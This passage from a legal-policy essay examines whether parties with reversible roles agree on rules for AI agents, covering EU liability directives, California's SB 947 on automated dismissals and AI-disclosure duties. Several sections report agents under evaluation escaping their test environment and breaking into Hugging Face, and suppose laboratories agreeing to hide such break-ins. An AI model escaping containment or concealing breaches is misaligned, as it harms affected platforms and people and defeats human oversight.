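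Consumer and civil liberties groups took the other side. The European consumer organisation BEUC and five other groups, including Mozilla, sent the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), which CDT (2025) also published. They asked the Commission to start work at once on new rules that would make it simpler for injured people to get compensation.

Governments did not divide so neatly. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects comments from 14 of them:

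- France wanted to stop negotiating. It thought its own law could handle AI, and recalled that most member states had expressed major reservations in May 2024.
- Italy would accept the presumption only if it did not become strict liability in disguise.
- Latvia suggested considering strict liability, particularly for AI systems that EU law prohibits.
- Belgium thought the rules too complicated for victims, who would still have to prove most of their case.
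- The Netherlands supported the aims but doubted that the text would achieve them.
- Croatia accepted the presumption because its law already had a similar one for dangerous objects and activities.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it that October. The announcement came just after a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), a legal scholar's account, accepts that American opposition may have had some influence but points out that the proposal was already in trouble.

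Companies and consumer groups disagreed as fixed roles would suggest. But the Commission attributed the directive's failure to the lack of agreement on a final text, and many of the governments' objections had little to do with either side's interests. Governments worried about how the directive would fit with national law, a concern that also made UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions hard to agree on. Belgium's main complaint was that the directive did too little for victims. The failure is therefore weaker evidence for the prediction than the lobbying alone would suggest.

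### The directive that passed

The revised Product Liability Directive is harder to reconcile with the prediction. The Commission proposed it alongside the AI Liability Directive, and it is stricter on companies because an injured person does not have to prove fault. It became law in 2024 and is due to apply from 9 December 2026.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in the heating agent caused the flood, the developer must compensate the woman downstairs for her furniture. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a developer can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while the developer still controls the software. The woman would no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage herself.

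She may have to wait for some of this, depending on where she lives. Each country must write the directive into its own law, and Januschewsky reports that in early December Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The directive also has large gaps. Verfassungsblog explains that it covers personal injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or harm to someone's reputation. It would therefore not compensate a woman if an agent published a false accusation about her, even if she lost her job as a result. It also doesn't cover property used only for business. If €5,000 of the damage in the flat was to the owner's work equipment, the developer would owe €15,000 instead of €20,000. The developer would owe nothing if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the agent went on sale.

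Developers and the people their products injure have the same fixed roles under both directives, so role reversibility cannot explain why the revised Product Liability Directive passed and the AI Liability Directive did not. A more likely reason is that Europe has had no-fault liability for defective products since 1985, so the first directive updated an existing law. The second would have changed how courts handle fault and causation, where national laws differ a good deal.

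A developer may also find no-fault liability easier to accept than it first appears, because it can spread the cost across its customers. Suppose it sells the heating agent to 10,000 customers and defects cause two floods a year, each doing €20,000 of damage. Adding €4 a year to each customer's price would cover the claims. Card networks could similarly afford to protect cardholders from fraud because merchants' fees helped pay for it.

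Timing also hurt the AI Liability Directive. Parliament suspended work on it until the EU had adopted the AI Act, its main law on AI safety, and by the time work resumed in 2024, the product rules were nearly finished. Industry could then argue that victims already had a remedy, which was true for the flood but not for the false accusation.

The directive does not cover damage to business property, leaving it to contracts and national law. Two companies that both use agents could each damage the other's equipment, so their roles are closer to reversible than those of a developer and a flat owner. The directive's purpose of protecting individuals is probably enough to explain the gap, though the gap is also what one might expect if businesses can settle such losses without help.

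The argument over AI liability resumed in autumn 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), based on interviews for Tech Policy Press, links the renewed calls for a law to recent incidents involving agents, some of which happened during testing. Product liability fits the testing incidents poorly because it covers products that a company has put on the market or into service. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing the rules back.

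### California's suit against OpenAI

In the most prominent American case, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Both let the state act for people who may not know that an agent has put them at risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The state did not bring a claim for negligence or product liability, but it describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), and foreseeability is an important part of most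 negligence claims.

California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, OpenAI's foundation and its company. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure, but the court orders probably matter more.

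OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes the company as wanting to "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". If OpenAI is right that every laboratory has the problem, each might be attacked by another's agents, so they should find it fairly easy to agree on how to report such incidents and repair the damage. Members of the public have no agents of comparable power, so role reversibility gives no reason to expect the laboratories to be as generous to the public as to each other.

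The suit is only weak evidence about agreement on a general rule. It concerns one company's conduct, no court has ruled on it, and the plaintiff is a state government with its own reasons for suing.

### Developers against deployers

The company that ran the heating agent and the developer that built it may also disagree about which of them should pay, as developers and deployers did in Mohanty's interviews. Their roles are mostly fixed, since a property manager rarely builds AI models, but they are less fixed than a victim's because some technology companies both build and run them.

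Developers and deployers have a contract, though, and can price the risk. Suppose claims arising from the heating agent average €10,000 a year. If the contract makes the developer pay them, the developer can charge that much more for the agent, and if it makes the property manager pay, the manager can ask for an equal discount. They may still haggle, but neither has much reason to insist on a particular rule about who pays, provided they can estimate the risk and both can afford the losses.

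The trade associations in MedTech Europe's statement wrote that companies already divide liability along supply chains in this way, and gave this as a reason to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. They had an interest in saying so, and such contracts are usually private. A small deployer that has to accept a large developer's standard terms may get no discount.

The revised product rules will make these contracts more important. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only causes a financial loss. A retailer that puts its name on another company's agent will therefore want the developer to promise to reimburse it. The injured person takes no part in that negotiation, and does not need to if the retailer can pay.

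### What an employer may let software decide

The roles of a warehouse worker and her employer are about as fixed as those of a victim and a developer. Her supervisor's position is more ambiguous because software may rate him too, but the company bears the cost of any rule about how it dismisses people.

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have regulated employers' use of automated decision systems (software that scores, ranks or recommends). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. In his veto message, he objected that the bill would have required notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and stopped employers from relying mainly on customer ratings (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto (CalChamber, 2025).

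Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in 2026. It did not require employers to give notice before using a system or to tell job applicants about it, and it allowed employers to use customer ratings. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Suppose the warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for packing too few boxes. Under the new law, the employer cannot dismiss her on that basis alone. If it relies mainly on the software, a person must look for supporting evidence, for instance by checking her personnel file or interviewing witnesses. If that person finds that her scanner was broken for two days, the employer cannot use the recommendation. If the evidence supports the dismissal, the employer must tell her that it relied mainly on software, that a person checked the result, and whom she can contact. CDF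 Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), from a law firm that represents employers, adds that she may ask for a description of the data about her that the software used. A violation can lead to a $500 penalty and to remedies such as reinstatement.

The state's main union federation sponsored the bill, and about 50 employers and employers' associations opposed it. The opponents were mainly from outside the technology industry and included winegrape growers, restaurants, hospitals, counties and school administrators, who have little in common except that they employ people. This fits the prediction, and it is better evidence than the dispute over the European directive, which is harder to interpret because governments were also concerned about national law.

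The employers' objections are less clear-cut. In their letter, they said they appreciated the concern about firing people solely on the basis of automated tools, but argued that the bill was too broad and would expose small employers to expensive litigation. They also complained that it dropped many of the concessions made in SB 7, although the committee's analysis describes it as significantly narrower than that bill.

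Employers and workers might agree on the review itself. Suppose a review takes $100 of a manager's time, one in twenty automated recommendations to dismiss is wrong, and replacing a good worker costs the employer $4,000. The review then avoids an average of $200 in replacement costs, leaving the employer $100 better off, so a sensible employer would do it without a law. The worker has much more at stake, perhaps $10,000 in lost wages, and may value the right to an explanation even when the software was correct. The employer gains nothing from explaining the decision and may give her grounds for a complaint by doing so.

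Most employers may already involve a person in decisions such as raises and layoffs. The bill's supporters cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for such decisions, and a fifth of those, or 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input.

### How the bill became law

Lawmakers made further concessions as the bill advanced. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue over violations, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They later changed "workers" to "employees" and dropped the mention of deactivation, when an app cuts off a driver or courier. Because the earlier definition had included independent contractors, the new wording probably excluded most drivers for Uber and Lyft, which had both opposed the bill. Lawmakers also replaced the right to a copy of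 one's data with a right to a description of it.

These changes did not produce consensus. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still listed the association as opposed after the governor signed the bill. Political pressure is a better explanation for the law. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions told Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, that their support would depend partly on nine AI bills. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

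Of the other new laws, one bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, another stops employers from using certain AI tools to infer workers' emotions, and a third requires more information about layoffs that AI causes (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, says in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) that employers had been operating with "literally no rules of the road". That is a slight exaggeration, because CDF Labor Law notes that state regulations against discrimination by automated systems had been in force since October 2025.

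### Scoring injury and management

The chances of benefiting in this table are again estimates.

| Rule question | Lowest chance of benefiting | Roles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer pay for injuries from defective software without proof of fault? | 0 for a company, since only people can claim | Fixed | Partly agreed |
| Should courts presume that a company's carelessness caused its AI system's output? | Near 0 for an AI company | Fixed | Not agreed |
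| Must a developer reimburse a deployer for claims over an agent? | Near 0 for a firm that only develops | Fixed | Partly agreed |
| Must a person check an automated decision to dismiss a worker? | Near 0 for an employer | Fixed | Not agreed |

The first rating is provisional, because companies cannot show that they follow a rule before it applies. Industry groups asked governments to put the product rules into practice, which suggests acceptance, but they also used those rules to argue against something they liked less. A reader might rate the last question as "partly agreed", since employers mostly objected to the notices and the risk of litigation. The third rating relies largely on the trade associations' own account.

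All four questions have fixed roles, and none is rated "agreed". That fits the prediction better than do the results for technical standards or website access, where parties with fixed roles sometimes agreed. But this section, like the one on website access, has no question with reversible roles for comparison, and people might disagree about injuries and dismissals even if their roles were reversible.

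### Settling the question by bargaining

Unions have sometimes won similar protections without a statute. The Teamsters' national contract with UPS, which runs until 2028, generally prevents the company from dismissing a driver solely because of GPS or similar tracking data, unless the driver was dishonest. This is close to the central rule in SB 947, and the parties' roles are just as fixed. If the contract were scored as a separate case, it would count as agreement and contradict the prediction.

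Bargaining power probably explains the exception. The Teamsters represent several hundred thousand UPS workers, and a strike would stop most of the company's American deliveries. Hollywood writers had to strike for nearly five months in 2023 before studios agreed not to make them use AI software. Actors struck for almost four months that year and won a rule requiring studios to get their consent and pay them before using digital replicas of them. The Hollywood contracts concern AI that does people's work, not AI that judges it, but they show that parties who will never change places can reach agreement if one side threatens a large enough loss or the other pays for what it wants.

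Outsiders can neither strike nor bargain before they are injured. The owner of the flooded flat had no work to withhold from the heating company, and the company had no reason to offer her anything before the flood.

SB 947 lets employers and unions negotiate a replacement for its rules. It does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets out wages and working conditions, and contains its own protection from management by algorithm. An employer with 1,000 unionised workers that expected to spend $200,000 a year on complying might offer part of that sum as higher pay in return for simpler procedures. The union can refuse and keep the statute's protection, which gives it a stronger bargaining position than it had before the statute. It cannot give up all protection, because the agreement must include some of its own.

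Most American workers have no union to make such a bargain. In California, their protection will depend on the statute and on how actively the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it.

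## How well the prediction holds, and what else could explain it

The ratings cover 19 rule questions about contracts, technical standards, payments, website access and injuries, plus four pairs of internet carriers used to illustrate the procedure. The prediction holds if parties with reversible roles agree on a rule, or if parties with fixed roles do not. The result is unclear if roles are mixed or agreement is only partial.

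| Rule question | Parties | Roles | Agreement | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a contract bind if software made it and nobody reviewed it? | Two businesses | Reversible | Agreed | Yes |
| Can an individual cancel a slip that a store's system gave no chance to correct? | Shopper and store | Fixed | Agreed | No |
| Can a business send electronic notices instead of paper ones? | Consumer and business | Fixed | Partly agreed | Unclear |
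| Do licence terms bind a customer who sees them only after paying? | Customer and software vendor | Fixed | Not agreed | Yes |
| Should tool providers use MCP's format? | Tool provider and AI application | Fixed | Agreed | No |
| Should a business's agent accept tasks in A2A's format? | Two businesses | Reversible | Partly agreed | Unclear |
| May a website slow down a bot that overloads it? | Website and bot operator | Fixed | Agreed | No |
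| Should bots identify themselves individually? | Website and bot operator | Fixed | Partly agreed | Unclear |
| Should firms use a common format to prove what a user authorised? | Shopper, shop and payment firms | Reversible or mixed | Partly agreed | Unclear |
| Must a consumer pay when her agent exceeds its instructions? | Consumer and payment firms | Fixed | Partly agreed | Unclear |
| Does a cardholder escape liability when a thief uses her card? | Cardholder and issuer | Fixed | Agreed | No |
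| Should search crawlers avoid pages on request? | Website and search engine | Fixed | Agreed | No |
| Should publishers have a standard way to refuse AI training? | Publisher and AI developer | Fixed | Partly agreed | Unclear |
| Should publishers have a standard way to refuse use in AI answers? | Publisher and AI developer | Fixed | Not agreed | Yes |
| May a store shut out a customer's shopping agent? | Store and agent provider | Fixed | Not agreed | Yes |
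| Must a developer pay for injuries from defective software without proof of fault? | Injured person and developer | Fixed | Partly agreed | Unclear |
| Should courts presume that a company's carelessness caused its AI's output? | Injured person and AI company | Fixed | Not agreed | Yes |
| Must a developer reimburse a deployer for claims over an agent? | Developer and deployer | Fixed | Partly agreed | Unclear |
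| Must a person check an automated decision to dismiss a worker? | Worker and employer | Fixed | Not agreed | Yes |
| Free exchange of traffic at about 2:1 | Level 3 and Comcast | Reversible, barely | Agreed | Yes |
| Free exchange of traffic at about 5:1 | Level 3 and Comcast | Mixed | Not agreed | Unclear |
| Free exchange of one-way traffic | Netflix and Comcast | Fixed | Not agreed | Yes |
| Free exchange of one-way traffic | Netflix and many other providers | Fixed | Agreed | No |

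Leaving out the carriers, the prediction held for six rules and failed for five, and the results for the other eight are unclear. There is full agreement on one of the three rules with reversible roles (33%) and five of the 16 with fixed roles (31%). If roles and agreement were unrelated, a result at least this favourable to the prediction would occur about 70% of the time. If partial agreement also counts, the rates rise to 100% and 69%, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 38% of the time.

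These figures don't support the prediction, but they don't refute it either, because three reversible cases are too few for a fair test. Even if all three had full agreement and nothing else changed, chance would still produce such a result 6% of the time.

A sympathetic critic could get that far fairly easily. A2A and the payment format may both win full agreement before their two-year periods end in 2027. If they did, and the critic dropped the MCP row because both of its sides gain, the figure would fall to 4%. A hostile critic would only need to lower the table's top rating, which relies on state legislation and an absence of recorded complaints, to "partly agreed". No rule with reversible roles would then have full agreement.

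A critic could also lower the rating for refusing AI training by one step and raise the rating for checking automated dismissals by one step, but the totals would not change.

In the ratings, rules with fixed roles range from full agreement to outright refusal. Role reversibility cannot explain that range because it predicts the same result for all of these rules.

### The duty to say that one is an AI

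Another rule with fixed roles has wide support in Europe. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply where it is obvious, or to some systems used in law enforcement. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, while penalties for high-risk AI were on hold. *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (Feleppa, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million.

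The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this works for agents. If a woman's agent phones a restaurant to book a table, it must tell whoever answers that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling. If the restaurant's own agent handles the booking and the exchange is not meant to reach a person, the duty does not apply. Because a supplier often cannot know in advance whom an agent will contact, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a person, and a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough.

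Some American states impose narrower duties. California's 2018 bot law bars people from hiding a bot's artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. Utah's law requires many businesses to disclose their use of generative AI only if a customer clearly asks.

A company that serves consumers through a chatbot almost never benefits from the notice, so the roles are fixed. They are less fixed between businesses, where a manufacturer's agent may email a supplier's sales clerk one week and the supplier's agent may email the manufacturer's clerk the next.

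Business groups accept the basic notice, though without much enthusiasm. DIHK, which represents the German chambers of commerce, grants in its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) that telling users they are dealing with an AI "may be both sensible and appropriate". Four technology associations sent the Commission a long list of complaints in their *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), but did not ask it to drop the notice. The think tank interface welcomed the notice in its *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations*, while calling disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust. A rating of "agreed" therefore seems fair, though it is based on the absence of objections, not on a count of companies that comply. The notice would be the sixth rule with fixed roles and full agreement.

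The parties agree less on the details. DIHK wanted one clear notice at the first point of contact. It argued that periodic reminders, or simultaneous notices in text, sound and icons, would teach people to ignore the notices. The final guidelines recommend combining formats as good practice and suggest reminders only where appropriate, for instance in long voice calls, so the Commission left companies some discretion.

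Companies also disagree about who should give the notice. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, complained that the draft created uncertainty for suppliers whose business customers adapt the product. If a bank customises a supplier's chatbot and removes the greeting that identifies it as an AI, each might blame the other. BSA (2026) also asked for exemptions for some business and professional uses.

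The sharper conflict is over separate duties in the same article, to mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes. The technology associations called these rules disproportionate. Months earlier, CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) had warned that users would tire of labels. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) opposed a plan to suspend labelling requirements, arguing that it would weaken consumer protection.

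The law also gives companies less freedom over marking. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a company may choose its own way of telling people they are dealing with an AI, but for marking and labelling it must either follow a code of practice or show its own method is equally adequate.

### Common formats and unequal power

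Rival companies' quick adoption of MCP looks like the solution to a coordination problem, in which roles hardly matter. If it is, companies should settle on whichever format has an early lead and keep using it without much enforcement. They should settle more slowly where supporting several formats at once is easy, as it is for payment processors.

Coordination doesn't explain the right to cancel a mistaken order, however. A store can offer that right whether or not any other store does.

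Often everyone wants a common rule, but each proposed rule favours a different party. Suppose a common format is worth $10 million to each of two companies if it is the company's own and $6 million if it is the other's. Both would rather accept the other's format than have no common format, but each will push for its own, and the one that can wait longer will probably win.

Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, found this pattern in international rules for radio, satellites and telephones. Countries mostly disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to choose, and their relative power explained the outcome. They created common rules for dividing up the radio spectrum, where no country could get its way alone, but not for observing other countries by satellite, where power was unequal and countries disagreed about basic principles.

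When roles are fixed, role reversibility predicts a standoff. Krasner's explanation predicts a rule that suits the stronger side, or no rule if that side can do as it likes without one. In the dispute over AI answers, the lack of a rule seems to fit Krasner's explanation, because a dominant search engine can use publishers' pages without agreeing to a vocabulary as long as few publishers can afford to block its crawler. Netflix's payments to Comcast and Visa's clause making cardholders responsible for their agents also fit his explanation.

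Other cases fit this explanation less well. Amazon is far larger than Perplexity but lost its injunction on appeal. California's employers failed to stop SB 947, the law on automated dismissals. No case could count against the explanation if every advantage that helped the winner counted as power, including Perplexity's stronger legal position and the unions' influence with the governor. A useful test would measure power beforehand, for instance by market share.

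### Rules that last

In Fon and Parisi's rescue model, parties that care more about the future are more willing to help first. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that patience can also delay agreement. Countries must agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and the longer they expect the deal to last, the more they gain by holding out for better terms.

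Suppose a publisher could get an extra $10,000 a year from AI companies by refusing to sign for a year, and the delay costs it $50,000. If the contract lasts two years, refusing loses $30,000. If the terms last 20 years, refusing gains $150,000, before discounting.

Fearon's examples are trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American team's authority from Congress ran out. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that advantage for little in return. Fearon reads this as a reason to pay for an arms race while waiting for a better deal. Countries tend to agree faster on short-lived matters, such as a joint statement about a hostage crisis. Fearon acknowledges that these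 comparisons are broad, because it is hard to measure how much leaders value the future.

For AI agents, Fearon's argument implies that contracts with an end date should be easier to agree on than lasting standards, even when the parties are the same. Publishers and AI companies have signed licences, while the working group on a common vocabulary has missed its deadlines. But publishers are paid for a licence and not for the vocabulary, so the difference may have nothing to do with duration. Companies adopted MCP within months even though they expected to use it for years, which looks like a counterexample. But Anthropic had already written it and rivals were free to adopt it or not, so there was little to bargain over.

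The argument also applies when roles are reversible. Two firms that expect to keep switching roles for decades have good reason to want a rule, but they also have good reason to haggle over it unless each is about equally likely to be in either role.

Bargaining can be even harder if one side expects to grow weaker. Tingley finds that when bargaining strength may shift, a higher chance of future dealings makes wasteful conflict more likely, because the side that expects to lose strength has more reason to fight early. For example, a publisher might sue now if it expects AI companies to need it less every year.

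Fearon also suggests that people may never seriously negotiate a rule they expect nobody could enforce, so a sample of negotiations will miss such rules. The 19 rule questions have the same gap, because somebody had to propose each rule before anyone could score it.

### Interests, burdens and shared values

Some rules may survive because they require nothing unwelcome of anyone. Goldsmith and Posner (1999), in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, examined supposed customs on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and jurisdiction at sea. They concluded that most of these reflected a coincidence of interest rather than cooperation. They attributed the rest to repeated dealings between pairs of countries or to coercion. Fon and Parisi leave practices based on a coincidence of interest out of their model, because nobody is tempted to break a rule that always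 suits everyone.

If parties follow a rule only because their interests coincide, compliance should weaken when those interests change, even if roles stay the same. Compliance with robots.txt weakened in roughly this way once AI companies were sending publishers far fewer readers than search engines had.

Coinciding interests are a less convincing explanation for the right to cancel a mistaken order. A store may well prefer to keep the money, and UETA forbids stores to remove the right by contract. That prohibition would be pointless if every store wanted to grant the right anyway.

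Such a store bears only a small burden, and small burdens explain more of the prediction's failures than anything else. A confirmation page prevents most cancellations, a search engine can skip a few pages, and a chatbot can identify itself in one sentence. Agreement is mostly partial or absent where the burdened party could lose a product or face large claims. The main exception is card fraud, where card issuers recover much of the expense through merchant fees.

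This explanation benefits from hindsight, because it is easy to call a burden small when nobody complained about it. A stronger test would be to estimate the burden as a share of each party's revenue before looking up the outcome.

People may also accept a rule because they think it is right. A company might tell callers that they are talking to an AI because hiding it would be dishonest. To tell whether people accept a rule for this reason or because its burden is small, one can look at what happens when the burden grows. The German chambers accept the basic notice but object to labelling an advertisement in which AI has changed only the scenery, partly because the label might put customers off. This suggests that the burden matters, but they also argue that the scenery doesn't mislead anyone about the product. That is an argument about honesty, so the case doesn't show which reason explains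 their position.

The dispute over SB 947 is better evidence. Employers said they shared the concern about firing people solely on a computer's recommendation, but they still opposed the bill. In the veil experiments, too, people who reasoned from identical positions still disagreed about who should get the ventilator. Shared values may help people agree on a principle, but they evidently don't guarantee agreement on a rule.

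The number of parties seems to matter least. Two companies fought for more than two years over the traffic between them, and two are now fighting in court over a shopping agent, but thousands of websites and crawlers followed robots.txt without negotiating.

### The missing comparison

Role reversibility and the size of the burden often give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when roles are fixed and the burden is small, or when roles are reversible and the burden is large.

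| Roles | Small burden | Large burden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | AI notices, cancelled slips, limits on overloading bots and search exclusions: all agreed | AI answers, shopping agents and the presumption of causation: not agreed. Card fraud: agreed |
| Reversible | A2A and payment records: partly agreed so far | No clear case |

Role reversibility predicts disagreement over the four rules with fixed roles and small burdens, but it is wrong about all four. A fairer test of the theory would look at rules with reversible roles and large burdens. If businesses that swap roles agreed on a rule that could ruin either of them in a single incident, a small burden could not explain their agreement.

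None of the 19 rules is a clear case. The rule that software can make binding contracts comes close, because one bad order can be disastrous. But businesses that trade automatically would lose far more without the rule, so on balance it burdens them very little. The UN model law's optional rule on unexpected actions is closer still, since either business could place a mistaken order that causes a large loss. But governments negotiated that rule, and nobody asked the businesses to choose.

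Delivering another network's traffic takes expensive equipment, but if two carriers each deliver as much as they send, neither ends the year much better or worse off. They therefore don't clearly supply the missing case of reversible roles with large burdens. Swapping roles always evens out burdens over time, so a scorer who measured them over a whole year would never find reversible roles and large burdens together. The scorer should measure the loss from a single incident instead.

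A rule about damage from escaped agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, would be a good test, because the losses could be large and any AI laboratory could find itself either responsible for the agents or harmed by them. Quick agreement among the laboratories on who repairs the damage would be the best evidence so far for role reversibility, while a fight like the one between publishers and AI companies over AI answers would be strong evidence against it.

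### When agreement is unfair or wasteful

Parties who swap roles can agree on rules that harm outsiders, as card-issuing banks and acquirers may have done to merchants. AI laboratories might similarly agree to forgive each other's break-ins and keep them secret, even from the people whose data leaked.

People may go along for generations with a rule that burdens them. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) shows how this can happen without unequal laws or a plan by the powerful. In its model, members of a rich group and a poor group meet in pairs and can cooperate only if both follow the same convention, which may be equal or unequal. One example is seating on segregated buses in the American South, where a black passenger who sat in the front and a white passenger who gave up a claim to that seat both defied the convention.

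Suppose a rich person and a poor person get 5 and 1 when both follow the unequal convention, 4 each when both follow the equal one, and nothing when they follow different conventions. The unequal convention is unfair, and it is also wasteful because it produces 6 in total instead of 8. But a poor person who switches to the equal convention alone gets nothing instead of 1. A rich person has reason to switch only when more than five-ninths of the poor have switched.

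Suppose that each poor person has a 10% chance of refusing in any round. With ten poor people, at least six must refuse in the same round to end the unequal convention, which happens about once in 6,800 rounds. With 1,000, at least 556 must refuse, which practically never happens. A rich group of only five can end an equal convention more easily than those 1,000 can end an unequal one. All five must insist on the unequal convention in the same round, which at the same 10% chance happens once in 100,000 rounds. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a central result of the model: a large disadvantaged group can be stuck with a bad convention because it is large.

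The result assumes that people who defy a convention do so in their own group's favour, not at random. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this: participants departed from their best response 20.85% of the time when that response meant following the convention they liked less, but only 2.25% of the time when it meant following the one they preferred.

The model leaves out organisations that help people act together, such as the union that won UPS drivers protection from dismissal based on tracking data. Most users of AI agents have no such organisation. A shopper who rejects an agent provider's standard terms will probably have to do without the agent, while a few large providers could keep similar terms without discussing them with each other.

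This is a problem for the agreement ratings, because they count wide adoption without sustained objection as agreement. Visa's rule that cardholders are responsible for what their agents do could rise from "partly agreed" to "agreed" by April 2028 only because nobody thinks it's worth suing over a purchase as small as a $90 lamp.

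## Deciding which questions need legislation

How easily parties agree on a rule is a poor guide to whether it needs a statute. Some disputes can stay unsettled without much harm. For example, payment firms have not settled on one format for recording what a shopper authorised, so processors support several. The New York Times and Amazon do not have to agree on whether AI companies ever needed permission to use articles, because their licence covers what Amazon may do.

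A rule may need legislation even when the parties agree on it. Few businesses objected to contracts made by software, but they needed to know that courts would enforce them, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gave them that assurance. Outsiders may also need protection from the agreement, as they would if AI laboratories agreed to hide each other's break-ins.

### How custom fails

Parisi thinks well of custom because people who make a rule by following it feel its burdens directly. But he describes several ways it fails, the most serious of which is weak enforcement. Punishing a rule-breaker deters others, yet the punisher bears the whole expense. Suppose a crawler ignores robots.txt on 1,000 websites, and a lawsuit costing $100,000 would save each site $2,000. The suit would save the sites $2 million in total, but no single owner would bring it.

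Parisi uses this problem to explain why ancient customs punished only a narrow range of wrongs, mostly those with an identifiable victim whose clan wanted to pursue the offender. Societies tended not to deal with wrongs that had many victims until a central authority had taken over enforcement. An agent that leaks a little information about each of a million people does that kind of harm. Parisi suggests letting people develop a rule among themselves and having a central authority enforce it.

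A bad rule can also become custom. People who lack information may copy an earlier choice even when their own judgement is against it, so a biased first mover can mislead everyone else. If other card networks assumed Visa had studied the matter and copied its clause on cardholders' responsibility for their agents, the clause could become normal practice without anyone comparing it with the alternatives.

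A bad rule may survive because changing it is expensive, which economists call path dependence. Suppose a weakness in how agents connect to tools would cause $80 million in losses, and fixing it would cost $5,000 for each of 10,000 servers, or $50 million. The fix is worthwhile, though it would have been far cheaper before anyone built the servers. But if users bear $60 million of the losses, the firms would spend $50 million to save only $20 million, so they will probably leave the weakness alone.

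Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, explains that informal rules have the best chance among people who trade repeatedly, because they can easily detect a breach and stop dealing with the offender. Strangers who occasionally injure each other lack these advantages, as when sparks from a railway set fire to a farmer's crops. The owner of the flat that an agent flooded is in much the same position as the farmer.

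Charny also points out that no single trader gains enough from formal rules to write them for the whole market. In his account, the American grain trade's association grew out of the populist farmers' movements of the nineteenth century. Leaving a question to standards therefore works only if somebody has a reason to write a standard, as Anthropic did with MCP.

### Which practices businesses want enforced

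Before the law can enforce a rule that businesses have agreed on, someone has to identify the rule, and watching how the businesses behave can be misleading. Bernstein (1996), in *Merchant law in a merchant court*, studied the National Grain and Feed Association, which has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896. Its arbitrators come from the industry and know its customs, but they refuse to let those customs, or the parties' own past dealings, override a written contract or the association's trade rules, though ordinary American courts often allow this.

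Bernstein's explanation is that businesses follow one set of norms to preserve a relationship and want another applied once it ends. Suppose a parts supplier usually phones to check strange orders from a good customer's agent, although their contract makes the customer pay for its agent's mistakes. If a court treated the calls as evidence of a duty to check, the supplier might stop making them.

The cotton trade follows a similar pattern. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) found that the trade had almost entirely replaced the public legal system with its own rules and arbitration. A significant share of the disputes that reached one of its tribunals were between parties who did not intend to deal with each other again. One mill's advice was to try for a friendly settlement and "go to arbitration when all else fails."

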